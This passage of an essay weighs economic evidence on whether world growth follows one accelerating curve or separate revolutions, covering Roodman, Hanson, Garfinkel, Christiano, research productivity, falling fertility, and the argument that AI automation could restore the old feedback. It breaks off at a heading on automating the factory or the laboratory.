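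But Roodman accepts that something outside the equation will take over at an unknown point, so 2047 cannot serve as a forecast. Neither can the 1 in 10⁶⁹ chance of avoiding an explosion, which holds only if the equation stays true all the way to infinity. Roodman concludes that the human system is unstable, and that output might someday "spike or plunge or follow a complicated path in between". He thinks artificial intelligence is the most plausible cause of another explosion if the long-run pattern continues, but the fit contains no information about causes. This conclusion is much weaker than a date, and it is compatible with so many futures that the main thing that could count against it is another century of steady growth.

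## One smooth curve or a few separate revolutions

In Roodman's equation, the farming and industrial revolutions are lucky stretches on a single accelerating path. The more familiar account divides history into a few long eras, each with its own way of producing things and its own roughly constant growth rate, and the long acceleration comes from one or two jumps between eras. The choice between the accounts is still open, as the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu remarks in Hear This Idea's *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI*. The two accounts can look nearly the same on a graph of twelve thousand years, but they give different reasons to expect another acceleration.

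### Foragers, farmers and industry

Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, quantified the view that growth came in separate eras. He took De Long's output series, replaced the figures before 10,000 BCE, and modelled world output as a sum of exponentially growing terms. Each term represents a growth mode, a way of producing things with its own constant growth rate.

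The growth rate of a sum like this can rise even though the growth rate of each part stays constant. Suppose people forage a constant 100 units of food a year and also farm 1 unit, which doubles every century. For the first few centuries, total food barely increases. After seven centuries they farm 128 units, more than they forage, and a few centuries later the total nearly doubles every century. Christiano, who mostly argues for a smooth curve, accepts this as a reason to expect a jump in growth when farming overtook foraging.

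Hanson needed four terms for a good fit. One of them, with a doubling time of 58 years, was the largest only from 1730 to 1903, and it seemed to be there just to make the industrial transition slower. So he replaced the plain sum with a formula that lets the speed of each transition vary. If x is the output of the old mode and y the output of the new one, total output is

$$\left(x^{a} + y^{a}\right)^{1/a}$$

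At a = 1 this is the plain sum. If a is very large, total output is simply the larger of the two, so growth switches abruptly from one rate to the other. The closer a is to zero, the longer the changeover takes. With this formula, three modes were enough:

| Mode | Doubling time | Becomes the largest mode | Doublings of world output | Value of a when it took over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE | 8.9 | – |
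| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 CE | more than 9.2 | 0.094 |

Farming replaced foraging fairly sharply, which Hanson attributes to their competition for the same land and labour. Industry came in gradually because it and farming helped each other. Better farming freed workers for industry, and industrial technology improved farming.

The last row needs more defence, because a doubling time of 6.3 years means growth of nearly 12 percent a year, which the world economy has never approached. Hanson argues that we are in the middle of a long transition and that the old mode is still holding total growth down. In his model the two modes are equal in size in 2020, so total growth that year should be about the average of their rates, or nearly 6 percent, and still rising. Actual growth is a little over 3 percent a year. (Hanson used the version of De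 Long's series that allows for new goods, but this adds only about 0.7 percentage points a year.) His model therefore overestimates recent growth much as Roodman's does, because both predict that growth should still be accelerating.

### Two transitions as a sample

To project the next mode, Hanson assumed that it would differ from the industrial mode about as much as earlier modes differed from their predecessors. In the table, farming grew 246 times as fast as foraging, and industry 144 times as fast as farming. For a third comparison, he used the largest animal brains, which have doubled in size about every 34 million years over the last 550 million. The foraging economy grew about 150 times as fast. Dividing industry's 6.3-year doubling time by these three factors gives a next mode that doubles output every 1.3, 2.3 or 2.1 weeks.

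To date the next transition, Hanson asked when industry would have doubled world output as many times as an earlier mode did. This gave 1976 and 1996, both past when he wrote. He then counted only the doublings after a mode becomes the largest, which moved the dates to 2067 and 2075. The comparison with brains gave 2072 or 2120, depending on the counting method.

These projections vary a lot with the choice of formula. The sum of four exponentials gives possible doubling times from under three weeks to four years. In a June 1998 email, *Long-Run Growth Trends*, Hanson had forecast between one month and four years. By December 2000, the abstract of the final version had a doubling time "measured in days, not years", though with the caveat that the history only "weakly suggests" this. The short estimates also rely on a 6.3-year doubling time for industry, which nobody has observed. At the actual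 growth rate of about 3 percent, output doubles every 23 years, only about 39 times as fast as under farming. Another speed-up of that size would give a doubling time of seven months.

Hanson checked his method by fitting the models to data that ended in 1900. The sum of four exponentials implied that output would grow 35-fold over the next century, and in his series it grew 37-fold. The formula he preferred implied only 22-fold growth because it put the industrial transition in 2060. But industrial growth was already under way in 1900, so this tests how well the models extend an existing growth mode, not whether they can predict a new one.

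We can get a rough idea of that by using only Hanson's values for brains, foraging and farming to predict industry. The predicted doubling time is between four and six years, close to the fitted 6.3. The predicted timing is much less accurate. If farming had lasted 8.9 doublings, as foraging did, it would have remained the largest mode until about the year 3200. An error of twelve centuries is only a little more than one doubling of a farming economy, but it would have made the forecast useless to anyone alive in 1700.

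Roodman objects to the theory behind the model. Taken literally, the model implies that the seeds of every economic revolution existed two million years ago and took different lengths of time to become measurable. If we run the 58-year mode backwards from 1730, its entire output is already less than one person's subsistence income by about the first century CE, and it would have to be even smaller at every earlier date. Growth in the formula also depends on the date, whereas a theory of growth should explain how the present state of the economy leads to the next one.

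Hanson suggests that a new mode might be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology, or that the chance of discovering one might rise with the economy's size. This mechanism answers Roodman's objection, but it also makes acceleration depend on size again, as in the growth law. Output doubled 8.9 times during the foraging era, and the growth rate then doubled 7.9 times with the shift to farming. Output doubled 7.6 times during the farming era, and the growth rate then doubled 7.2 times with the shift to industry. Over many doublings, Hanson's modes resemble a hyperbolic path with a B of about 0.9, except that the growth rate rises in steps.

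Extending the sequence of growth modes leads to the same strange result as extending the smooth curve. If the next mode doubled output every two weeks and lasted for nine doublings, it would end in less than five months. The mode after that would double output about every two hours, and the next one in under a minute. Roodman points out that such a sequence ends in a singularity even though growth within each mode is exponential. Hanson did not think the sequence could continue forever, and he expected the economy to reach fundamental physical limits at most a few decades after the next transition.

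### Growth before 1750

Garfinkel doubts that growth followed one smooth curve, but he doesn't propose a regular sequence of growth modes instead. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, he compares a hyperbolic trend from the start of farming to the twentieth century with a single change in how growth worked around the industrial revolution. Both include faster growth after 1750, so that increase doesn't favor either one. They differ on whether the growth rate was already rising with the size of the economy before then.

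Garfinkel fitted the growth law to the population figures from 10,000 BCE onward, adding later dates one at a time. His estimate of B is not clearly above zero until the data reach about 1750. With data up to 1700, the confidence interval runs from roughly −0.2 to 0.5.

The early dates are thousands of years apart and the later ones much closer together, so Garfinkel also weighted each observation in proportion to the time it covers. His estimate of B is then above zero for most of the end dates he tried. But this is mainly due to one observation, the growth from 10,000 to 5000 BCE, around the first transition to farming. Without it, B is again not clearly positive until about the industrial revolution. From 5000 BCE until a couple of centuries before the industrial revolution, an exponential curve fits the data better than a hyperbola with B = 1.

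Including the modern figures makes B positive, but a single jump in growth would do the same. Garfinkel's example is a series with no growth before 1700 and steady growth of 2 percent a year afterwards. Growth doesn't depend on size in either period, but the regression still gives a positive B, because size and growth are both higher in the later period. If population grows by 0.05 percent a year when it averages 50 million, and by 1 percent a year when it averages 1.5 billion, it is 30 times larger and growing 20 times faster in the second period. A curve through those two points has a B of about 0.9. Kremer's estimate of about 1 from the full record is therefore weak evidence that growth had been accelerating all along.

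Garfinkel's interval is also wide. If population rises a hundredfold, a B of −0.2 cuts the growth rate by 60 percent, and a B of 0.5 multiplies it by ten. The regression rules out Kremer's value of 1 but not a moderate acceleration. Roodman and Garfinkel agree that any B above zero leads to a singularity if the trend continues, so rejecting 1 doesn't rule one out. At B = 0.3, an economy growing at 3 percent a year would reach infinite output in about 111 years. Garfinkel also used ordinary random errors, while Roodman used shocks that carry over from one date to the next. Garfinkel gives his result little weight either way because so many of the population figures are guesses.

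Roodman also objected that fitting a smooth curve to a series with a sudden step, like the jump in 1700 in Garfinkel's example, produces errors that cluster, with the series below the curve for a long stretch and then above it. Kremer checked his regression for patterns in the errors, and Garfinkel's example doesn't address those checks. The test is sensible, but Roodman's own curve also does badly on it, and he accepts that growth may be "best seen as episodic".

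### Running growth backwards

In his replies to Garfinkel, Christiano argued that a regression on growth rates is too sensitive to noise and that comparing long stretches of time makes more sense. Suppose output grew fivefold between the years 1 and 1700. If it had grown at the same rate for the previous ten thousand years, it would have multiplied by 5 to the power 10,000/1,700, or about 13,000. The 170 million people in Kremer's table for the year 1 would then have descended from a world population of about 13,000, not 4 million. Even ancient data are unlikely to be that inaccurate, so growth must have been slower before the year 1 than after it.

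The next table shows how much the result depends on the starting figures.

| Growth assumed | Growth over 10,000 years at the same rate |
|---|---|
| Fivefold, years 1 to 1700 (Christiano's figure) | about 13,000-fold |
| 2.5-fold, years 1 to 1500 (Kremer's table) | about 450-fold |
| Twofold, years 1 to 1500 | about 100-fold |

In Kremer's table, population grew about 42-fold between 10,000 BCE and the year 1. The 13,000 figure is far larger partly because Christiano included the years from 1500 to 1700. He says that anyone who believes in two revolutions must date the start of the industrial one to 1500 or earlier, so those two centuries shouldn't count as ordinary farming growth. He also accepts that if the population figure for the year 1 is too low by half, population only about doubled from then to 1500. The calculation then gives a hundredfold increase over the previous ten thousand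 years, which he calls much more plausible. So without the years after 1500, the argument is only as strong as the population estimate for the year 1.

Christiano agrees that this part of the record is too noisy to support either side, but he thinks it matters less than Garfinkel thinks it does. His hypothesis is that the wait for a significant acceleration tends to be a small multiple of the current doubling time, so to test it we should measure the record in doublings rather than years. In the figures used earlier, world output doubled about seven times between 10,000 BCE and 1500 and about eight times since. By this measure, the last five centuries contain at least as much evidence as the eleven thousand years before them. If accelerations instead come at random points in calendar time, a thousand years of farming should count as much as a thousand recent years. We can't use the data to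 choose between these assumptions, because we need one of them to decide how much weight each part of the data should get.

### The price of extra parameters

The period since 1500 is the hardest for a model with a few separate exponentials to fit. In Roodman's figures, growth took more than two centuries to climb to its post-1950 peak, rather than jumping straight from a farming rate to an industrial one. Christiano says three exponentials fit this period terribly.

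Hanson could match it only by adding a fourth mode or by letting the transition last for centuries. Each exponential has a starting level and a growth rate, so the sum of four has eight adjustable numbers. The version with three modes also has eight, including the two values of a, while a simple hyperbolic curve has three. Hanson reports an average error of 1.8 percent for the sum of four and 10 percent for the best hyperbola, but we'd expect a formula with so many more adjustable numbers to fit better.

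Christiano adds that the prior probability of a flexible model has to be divided among the many histories it allows. Even someone who thinks separate modes and a smooth curve are equally likely should therefore give any particular set of modes a lower probability than the curve before looking at the data. He also fitted spliced curves to simulated economies in which growth accelerated continuously but with random shocks. The spliced curves often fitted well, even though the simulated growth had no real breaks.

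Garfinkel doesn't defend the exact shape of Hanson's curve, because he sees no reason why growth during a transition should look like the sum of two exponentials. Industrial methods reached different countries at different times. New crops from the Americas also raised population from the sixteenth century onward, which may have been a fluke. These points are reasonable, but Christiano replies that they make the theory less informative about the future. If revolutions can take almost any shape and happen for almost any reason, it's hard to be confident that another one isn't coming.

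Separate statistical evidence for breaks in the modern period comes from *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023), which finds that total factor productivity grows by a roughly constant amount each year, not by a constant percentage, and that the amount rose around 1650, 1830 and 1930. *Is Growth Additive?* (Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) also finds the additive pattern. The breaks support the idea that growth rises in steps, but these steps are smaller and more frequent than Hanson's. With three steps in less than three centuries, it matters much less whether growth is described as a series of steps or as a noisy curve.

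### Why Britain and not China?

Garfinkel prefers a one-off transition more because of economic history than because of the regressions. The historians he has read mostly think the industrial revolution changed how growth worked. In Robert Allen's account, for example, expanding trade made wages in England unusually high, while coal there was unusually cheap. Machines that saved labour by burning coal were therefore worth inventing in England but would have lost money elsewhere. Once people had developed them, further research became profitable too, and the new methods spread to other countries.

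This helps explain why the industrial revolution was so local. China had about thirty times as many people as Britain and a similar level of technology, but made little technological progress in the same period. If the number of potential inventors was the main cause, the revolution seems much more likely to have started in China. (Kremer would answer that the relevant population is everyone who can share ideas, which explains why the world as a whole sped up but not why Britain led.) Garfinkel also cites modern Korea, where the South's economy may have grown about ten times as fast as the North's for much of their history, so bad institutions alone can hold growth far below what is possible. Before 1800, every country may have faced similar barriers.

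Energy was probably one of them. Before coal, almost all useful energy came from plants, which people ate, fed to animals or burned. Wind and water helped, but nobody could store their power or send it elsewhere. Garfinkel thinks this put a soft ceiling on output per person that fossil fuels removed.

Christiano objects that this account has too many causes. Garfinkel lists differences in energy, transport, education, finance, attitudes to commerce and organised research. If these had changed independently, growth would have risen gradually, as the smooth curve implies, so a sudden break requires them to have changed together. Garfinkel replies that they did change within the same few centuries, whatever the reason, and that some of them probably caused others.

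The timing of coal is awkward for Garfinkel, because growth had already sped up before 1800 and he agrees that coal mattered little until the nineteenth century. He attributes the earlier acceleration to trade and new crops, which he says prepared the way for a tipping point. Christiano answers that a forecaster would mostly want to predict that earlier acceleration, whatever caused the later tipping point.

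Christiano thinks a delay of a few centuries in China is too short to matter. In a model like Roodman's, chance can shift a takeoff from the farming era by around 500 years, so China might well have industrialised some centuries after Europe. Garfinkel cites historians who see no sign that China was heading that way, and one set of estimates in which its industrial sector shrank by half between 1600 and 1840. Both positions are consistent with the record. But if 500 years count as noise, almost no single country's history could refute the smooth curve, and the curve is of little use for predicting when any particular takeoff will happen.

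### The odds of another jump

Garfinkel concludes that we have less reason to expect an explosion in growth than the hyperbolic trend suggests. If the industrial revolution removed a barrier that can only be removed once, there is no trend to extend, and the growth rate could stay where it is, or fall if most of the transformative inventions have already been made.

However, Roodman pointed out that Hanson's separate modes also lead to very fast growth, so giving up the smooth curve doesn't by itself make a singularity less likely. Garfinkel partly agreed, writing that if growth has jumped twice, the chance of at least one more jump should be above 50 percent. Laplace's rule of succession, which starts by treating every possible probability as equally likely, gives 3 in 4 after two jumps. Neither figure includes a date, and two cases are very little evidence.

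Estimating when the next jump will come requires an assumption about whether to count in years or in doublings of output, which is where Garfinkel and Christiano differed earlier. If there have been two jumps since 10,000 BCE, they have averaged one every 6,000 years, which makes the chance of another by 2100 about 1 percent. They have also averaged one every eight doublings of output. At 3 percent growth, output will double about three more times by 2100, which raises the chance to about a third. Both estimates are crude, and both are too high because the count starts just before a jump, but most of the disagreement about the next century comes from the difference between them.

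Philippon's smaller breaks give a similar range. According to The Roots of Progress, a blog on the history of technology, he suggests a 0.5 to 1 percent chance of a break each year, or a 31 to 52 percent chance of another by 2100. The blog calls the suggestion unsatisfying because long-run growth has probably been superexponential. It also raises the question of how large the jumps are. Growth between breaks adds a constant amount each year, so the percentage growth rate falls, and a new break might only restore the growth we are used to.

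Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* treats Hanson's projection as the natural replacement if the smooth curve is wrong. It calls the projection a reasonable best guess, but concedes there is no very strong reason to expect growth modes to follow a regular pattern. It also argues that the theoretical case for explosive growth from automation would still hold without the historical trend, though somewhat less strongly.

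Roodman thinks that even a little weight on his stochastic model should make us take extreme outcomes more seriously, because the model's expected future output is infinite. That is true, but any chance of infinite output makes the expected value infinite, whether the chance is one in ten or one in a trillion, so we can't use it to decide how much weight the model deserves.

In an earlier post, *Hyperbolic growth*, Christiano expected that within 20 to 80 years the world economy would be doubling every few years. He considered this less speculative than assuming that the slowing growth of the last forty years would continue forever. In the exchange with Garfinkel, he still thought further acceleration was the most likely single outcome, but said that history alone supports only "maybe, maybe not". He thinks that is enough to reject a strong presumption that the future will resemble the recent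 past. To reach a firmer conclusion, he looks at what is happening in technology.

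## Why growth stopped accelerating in the twentieth century

For most of history, a society that grew richer soon grew larger. This stopped being true of the richer countries in the late nineteenth century and of most others during the twentieth. As incomes rose, families had fewer children. This change, called the demographic transition, is the usual explanation for why the long acceleration ended. Output kept growing, but this growth no longer raised the number of people who could find new ideas.

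The transition takes several generations because death rates usually fall decades before birth rates do. Until birth rates fall too, the population grows faster than ever. This is why world population growth did not peak until 1968, nearly ninety years after families in the richer countries began to shrink.

The United Nations' latest projections, *World Population Prospects 2024*, give an 80 percent chance that world population will peak this century, up from about 30 percent a decade earlier. According to *Global Population to Peak This Century*, a summary by the International Institute for Sustainable Development, women now have 2.3 children on average, down from 3.3 in 1990. More than half of all countries are below 2.1, roughly the number that keeps a population stable. The UN expects world population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and fall to 10.2 billion by 2100.

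Even these figures may be too high. Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time* reports on a 2026 paper by the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, who updated the UN's estimates with recent birth registrations. They calculate that global fertility in 2026 is at most 2.19 children per woman, just below their estimated replacement rate of 2.20, and they expect population to peak at around 9 billion in about 2056. They accept that a gap of 0.01 is well within measurement error. The evidence of a fall in middle-income countries is stronger. In 2025 women had 1.51 children on average in Mexico, 1.01 in Colombia and 0.87 in Thailand, so very small families are no longer limited to rich countries.

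But falling fertility alone can't explain why growth held steady in the twentieth century. The number of researchers rose enormously even as fertility fell, which in Romer's model would have made growth speed up. For growth to stay steady, β, which measures how fast ideas get harder to find, must also be high enough to cancel the effect of the extra research.

### Fewer children, more schooling

In *Population, Technology, and Growth*, Galor and Weil (2000) tried to explain the stagnation, the takeoff and the fall in fertility with a single set of equations. Economists call this approach unified growth theory.

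Parents in the model divide their time between having more children and educating each child better. Schooling is most valuable when technology is changing quickly, because inherited skills go out of date and educated people adapt more easily. For thousands of years technology changes too slowly to make schooling worthwhile, so parents use any extra income to have more children. The growing population finds ideas faster, and eventually technology changes quickly enough to make schooling worthwhile. At first incomes rise so much that parents can afford both more children and more schooling, and population growth speeds up. As the return to schooling keeps rising, parents have fewer children and educate each one better.

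This theory is attractive because it explains how the feedback ends without any outside cause for the fall in fertility. Accelerating growth itself creates the conditions in which parents choose small families. France fits the theory poorly, since its birth rate began to fall in the late eighteenth century, well before the country industrialised or sent most of its children to school.

Galor and Weil explain why higher output stopped leading to more people, but the steady growth that follows is built into their equation for ideas. In their model, technology's growth rate depends on the population's size and education, but not on how advanced technology already is. This is equivalent to setting β to zero, so a population of constant size and schooling keeps technology growing at a constant percentage rate forever.

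### Eighteen times as many researchers

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, tested whether β is zero. For each field, they divided the percentage growth of something research is meant to improve by the number of researchers. If β is zero, this ratio, which they call research productivity, should stay constant. To count researchers, they divided spending on research and development by the wages of skilled workers, so a million dollars of laboratory equipment counts as the number of researchers who could be hired for that sum.

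| Field | What research improved | Progress | Rise in research effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | Transistors per chip | Steady 35% a year | 18-fold |
| Crops, 1969–2009 | Yields of major US crops | Steady 1.5% a year | 6-fold to 24-fold |
| Medicine, 1970–2015 | New drugs approved each year | Less than doubled | 9-fold |
| US economy, since the 1930s | Total factor productivity | Growth flat or falling | About 20-fold |

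The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years throughout the period, a regularity known as Moore's law. If β were zero, the eighteenfold increase in research effort should have raised growth in chip density from 35 percent a year to 630 percent, but it stayed at 35 percent.

The evidence from medicine is the most mixed. Besides counting new drugs, Bloom and colleagues compared the years of life saved from particular diseases with the number of clinical trials and publications about them. For cancer, research productivity rose until the mid-1980s. After that, the years of life saved per 100,000 people for each trial fell from more than eight to just over one by 2006.

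To estimate β, they divided the yearly percentage fall in research productivity by the yearly percentage growth in technology, assuming that twice as many researchers make twice as much progress (λ = 1). Research productivity in chips fell by about 7 percent a year while density grew by 35 percent, which gives a β of 0.2. For the whole economy, research productivity fell by about 5 percent a year while technology grew by about 1.6 percent, which gives a β of 3.1.

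Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the economy as a whole, yet chips have a far lower β, because the first comparison is per year and the second is per doubling of technology. Each doubling of chip density took only about 15 percent more researchers than the one before, but the doublings came every two years. Doubling the economy's technology takes more than eight times as many researchers as the previous doubling, but it happens only about once every four decades. Research productivity in an industry can therefore fall quickly from year to year even while its technology improves very fast.

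These results explain why economic growth didn't collapse when fertility fell. American research effort grew by around 4 percent a year, several times as fast as the population, and filled the role that population growth had played in the farming era. That increase was just about enough to keep economic growth steady.

### Harder to find, or harder to sell

β = 3.1 is a rough number. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, describe the division of one growth rate by another as a naive method, suitable for rough estimates. They have a worse problem with the data. A minimal test of any measure of research effort is that it should help to predict progress, yet they report that in practice it often fails to beat a model in which research has no effect at all (λ = 0). Research and technology have both risen fairly smoothly, and two smooth trends tell us little about how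 one responds to the other.

It is also hard to know whose research to count. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the falling price of light, but they could not assemble a series for all the research that contributed to it, which included work on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs. The same difficulty affects the cases they kept. A young field starts with almost no specialists, so a count of them alone can grow much faster than all the research the field draws on, making ideas look harder to find than they are.

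Another possibility is that the average researcher has become less talented. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, cite a 2024 paper by Ekerdt and Wu in which people differ in their talent for research. As the profession expands, it takes in people less suited to it, and average productivity falls for a while even if ideas are as easy to find as ever. The true β would then be below 3.1. But expanding research further would be no more rewarding, since the next recruits would presumably be even less suited to it.

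Fort and colleagues' own objection is more basic: Bloom and colleagues observe growth, not ideas, and assume that slower growth per researcher means fewer ideas per researcher. *Something Is Getting Harder to Find But It's Not Ideas* compares this to watching a car burn more and more fuel while gaining speed at a constant pace, and concluding that speed itself makes further speed harder to gain, when the fuel tank might be leaking.

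Fort and colleagues tried to measure the two steps separately, using records of American firms from 1977 to 2021, with patents as a stand-in for ideas. Real research spending tripled over the period while growth in sales per worker stayed roughly flat, as Bloom and colleagues would expect. But patents per research dollar went up. In the late 1970s, a firm that spent 10 percent more on research later got about 2.6 percent more patents, and by the 2010s about 4.8 percent more. Earlier studies had found patents per researcher falling, but they mostly covered manufacturers or listed companies, whose share of American patenting has shrunk.

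Those percentages mainly concern λ, the return to extra research at a given time. The more relevant test for β is whether firms get fewer patents from the same research spending than they used to. Only two of the 18 versions of that test show a statistically significant long-term decline.

Fort and colleagues find that the result also holds for breakthrough patents, those whose wording differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. They also find that firms whose stock of patents grows faster see faster growth in sales per worker, and that this link hasn't weakened. Both findings respond to the concern that a patent now represents less innovation than it used to, because the law has changed and firms may now patent trivial things.

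In their figures, the missing growth appears as a slowdown common to all firms, especially after 2002, regardless of what each firm patents. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* attributes this slowdown to weaker market competition. It cites research by Ryan Decker and colleagues in which individual firms' productivity grew as fast as before, but less productive firms gained market share from more productive ones. It also notes that the average new patent's stock market value has fallen. If weaker competition is the cause, more competition could bring growth back.

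Fort and colleagues also suggest that firms may now gain less from other firms' ideas. This would support much of Bloom and colleagues' argument, because Romer's theory depends on ideas helping people other than their inventors. A patent can also raise a firm's sales by taking customers from its rivals, which adds nothing to total sales. A comparison between firms can therefore show a strong link between patents and firm growth even while each idea does less for the whole economy.

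Markets are also unlikely to explain the whole record since the 1930s. If β were zero, a twentyfold rise in research should have raised growth from 2 percent to about 9 percent, even with heavy duplication (λ = 0.5). Worse competition could plausibly lower growth by one percentage point, but not by seven. According to an essay for the OECD that reviewed the debate, there is considerable agreement that constant percentage improvement has tended to require more and more research. This matters more for a growth forecast than whether the difficulty arises in the laboratory or at a later stage.

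### Constant amounts instead of constant percentages

Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a brief comment on Bloom and colleagues' paper, questions why constant percentage growth should be the benchmark. Philippon's *Additive Growth* gives some reason to doubt that it should. If technology rises by a constant amount each year, as Philippon found, we should expect its percentage growth to fall, and the productivity slowdown of recent decades needs no special explanation.

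Suppose technology starts at 100 and initially grows by 2 percent a year. After 20 years it reaches 140 if it gains 2 points every year, and 149 if it gains 2 percent. Mismeasurement could easily hide a gap of that size. After a century it reaches 300 if it gains 2 points every year, and 724 if it gains 2 percent. In the first case, growth has slowed to 0.67 percent a year.

There are about twenty times as many researchers now as in the 1930s, yet under Philippon's straight-line growth they produce the same yearly gain. Each researcher therefore adds far less even in absolute terms, so β must still be well above 1 if growth is additive.

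Whether technology appears to grow in a straight line also depends on how it is defined. In the standard model of production, machines accumulate as technology improves, so output per worker rises in proportion to technology to the power 1.5. If technology follows a straight line, output per worker curves upward. An economist who instead defines technology as whatever multiplies the productivity of workers will find, from the same data, that technology itself curves upward. Erdil and colleagues note that it is often unclear whether a measure of progress, its logarithm or its exponential belongs in the equation for ideas. Philippon's result therefore describes TFP as economists usually define it and does not establish a law about knowledge.

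Fort and colleagues mention Philippon only in a footnote, where they say that the rising response of patents to research spending suggests, indirectly, that ideas don't grow in a straight line. This is weak evidence, because their data cover the number of patents firms get but not how much each one adds to TFP. A stronger objection is that Philippon's line has breaks where it gets steeper. With enough breaks, straight segments can follow almost any upward curve. The additive model may well be the better guide for the next twenty years, but over two centuries most of the increase in the yearly gain comes from the breaks, which the model doesn't explain.

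### When research effort stops outrunning population

On this account, if steady growth needed research effort to rise by 4 percent a year, and population is heading for a peak, growth should slow.

In Jones's accounting, population growth accounts for only about a fifth of recent American growth, and rising education, which can't go on forever, accounts for about a quarter. If all the temporary sources stopped tomorrow while population kept growing at its past pace, growth in income per person would eventually drop from 2 percent a year to about 0.4 percent. Population won't keep growing that fast, though. The UN's projection implies population growth of only about 0.37 percent a year between now and the peak.

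The slowdown would be gradual. Suppose technology now grows by 1.3 percent a year, β is 3.1, and research effort grows only as fast as the UN's projected population. Technology's growth rate would fall to about 0.45 percent by 2084. By then, technology would be about 50 percent better than today, whereas at a constant 1.3 percent it would more than double.

But research doesn't have to slow to the pace of population growth so soon. Only about one person in a thousand worldwide works as a researcher. If that share rose by 3 percent a year, it would take about 150 years to reach one in ten. Jones also stresses how much talent has gone to waste because China and India were poor and because inventing was largely closed to women. Research can't outgrow population forever, but we can't infer from that when it will have to slow. The practical limit is more likely to be how many people are good at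 research and how much of their income societies will spend on it.

A shrinking population is a different matter. In *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), Jones asked what happens to these models if fertility stays below replacement. Take a research effort that shrinks by a fixed percentage η every year. In the idea production function with λ = 1, technology to the power β rises each year by an amount proportional to research effort. Those yearly additions now shrink like the terms of a half plus a quarter plus an eighth, so they have a finite sum. If g is technology's current growth rate, then

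$$\frac{\text{highest level technology ever reaches}}{\text{level today}} = \left(1 + \frac{\beta g}{\eta}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The table starts from 1.3 percent growth and gives the limit as a multiple of today's technology.

| β | Research effort shrinks 0.5% a year | Research effort shrinks 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.5 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| 3.1 | 2.0 | 1.7 |

A decline of 1 percent a year isn't extreme. At Mexico's present fertility, each generation is about 28 percent smaller than the one before, which is a fall of about 1.1 percent a year if a generation is thirty years. Surprisingly, growth also ends in the row for β = 0. Romer's model allows endless growth with a constant number of researchers, but not with a shrinking number, so this conclusion doesn't depend on ideas getting harder to find.

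Jones calls this outcome the Empty Planet, after a book about falling birth rates. Living standards level off while the population shrinks towards zero. He also finds that if a society waits too long to encourage larger families, even the best policy may no longer restore growth.

The forecast makes the very strong assumption that fertility will stay below replacement for centuries. Fertility differs between families and communities. If children tend to have families as large as the ones they grew up in, people with large families will make up a larger share of each generation, and the decline might reverse. The UN projects that the population in 2100 will be only about 1 percent below its peak, so for this century a slower rise in research effort is a better-founded prediction than an empty planet. The forecast also assumes that people, rather than machines, will continue to do the research.

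### What the steady century can tell us

The steady growth of American income per person has outlasted two world wars and the Great Depression. Asterisk says it would be an incredible coincidence if every policy and event over such a long time had happened to combine into a constant rate. This is the best argument for treating steady growth as a lasting regime with a single deep cause.

Jones's accounting implies that something like this coincidence did happen, with several temporary sources of growth adding up to a nearly constant rate. I find this uncomfortable but not absurd. Four or five slow-moving trends can combine to give nearly steady growth for a few generations, and governments and firms may have spent more on research partly because progress was becoming harder to achieve. Anyone who thinks the regime is lasting has to explain what held growth at 2 percent while research effort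 rose twentyfold. The candidate explanations, such as Peretto's model, in which the number of firms keeps growing, have problems of their own.

A sustained slowdown in research would help distinguish between these views. If research effort levelled off for thirty years and productivity kept growing at its old percentage rate, that would be strong evidence against the semi-endogenous account. Nobody has observed this yet. Over about fifty years, productivity growth in the advanced economies slowed although research effort kept rising. This counts against a lasting regime and fits the start of a slowdown, but worse markets could also have caused it. And if productivity follows Philippon's straight line, its percentage growth rate falls even in an economy where nothing has gone wrong. Comparing countries doesn't help much, because each country also uses ideas developed elsewhere.

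The growth rates of the last century are consistent with both a lasting slowdown and a pause in the longer acceleration, because the same equations produce both. Growth fades if people remain the scarce input to research, and it speeds up again if output can once more buy an input that does their work. The useful evidence is whether research spending has started to buy such an input as well as people's time.

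Projecting 2 percent annual growth is a choice of curve, although forecasters often treat it as the cautious assumption and everything else as speculation. The choice depends on the period. A forecaster who extended the prevailing growth rate in 1700 would have predicted almost no growth in income per person. Even for the modern period, a constant percentage and a constant yearly amount fit the recent past about equally well, but over the next century the first would multiply technology by seven and the second by three. To prefer the constant percentage, a forecaster needs a reason to believe either that research effort will keep growing several times as fast as population or that ideas will stop getting harder to find.

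## Whether machines can restore the missing feedback

In rich countries, higher output no longer adds to the number of people who might have new ideas, but it does buy more machines. If those machines could do the work that people do, including research, extra output could once more enlarge the workforce. Davidson's 2021 report sets out this argument in detail, building on earlier growth models with AI. The argument runs roughly as follows:

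1. Output once raised the population, and more people found more ideas, which raised output again.
2. From about 1880, richer families had fewer children, so higher output stopped adding to the number of people.
3. Output can still buy machines.
4. If machines can do people's work, in laboratories as well as factories, buying machines enlarges the workforce.
5. Labour is then an accumulable input again, and the old feedback returns.

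The first two steps are the population account of the long acceleration and its end, so they have the same difficulties as that account. Nobody disputes the third step. The fourth is a claim about engineering, and the fifth is a claim about economics.

The equations are the same whether the extra workers are people or machines. Trammell and Korinek point out that Kremer's model of population also describes a fully automated economy, with capital in place of people.

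A rival explanation for step 2 is that growth stopped accelerating because ideas suddenly became much harder to find, in which case extra workers might not bring the acceleration back. Davidson checked this in several growth models and found that growth would have kept accelerating if population had kept responding to output, even with today's steep diminishing returns. In these models, the demographic transition would have stopped the acceleration even if ideas had been much easier to find. This fits the earlier result that growth accelerates at any β below 10 if people, skills and machines all grow with output and land's share of production is a tenth.

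### Automating the factory or the laboratory

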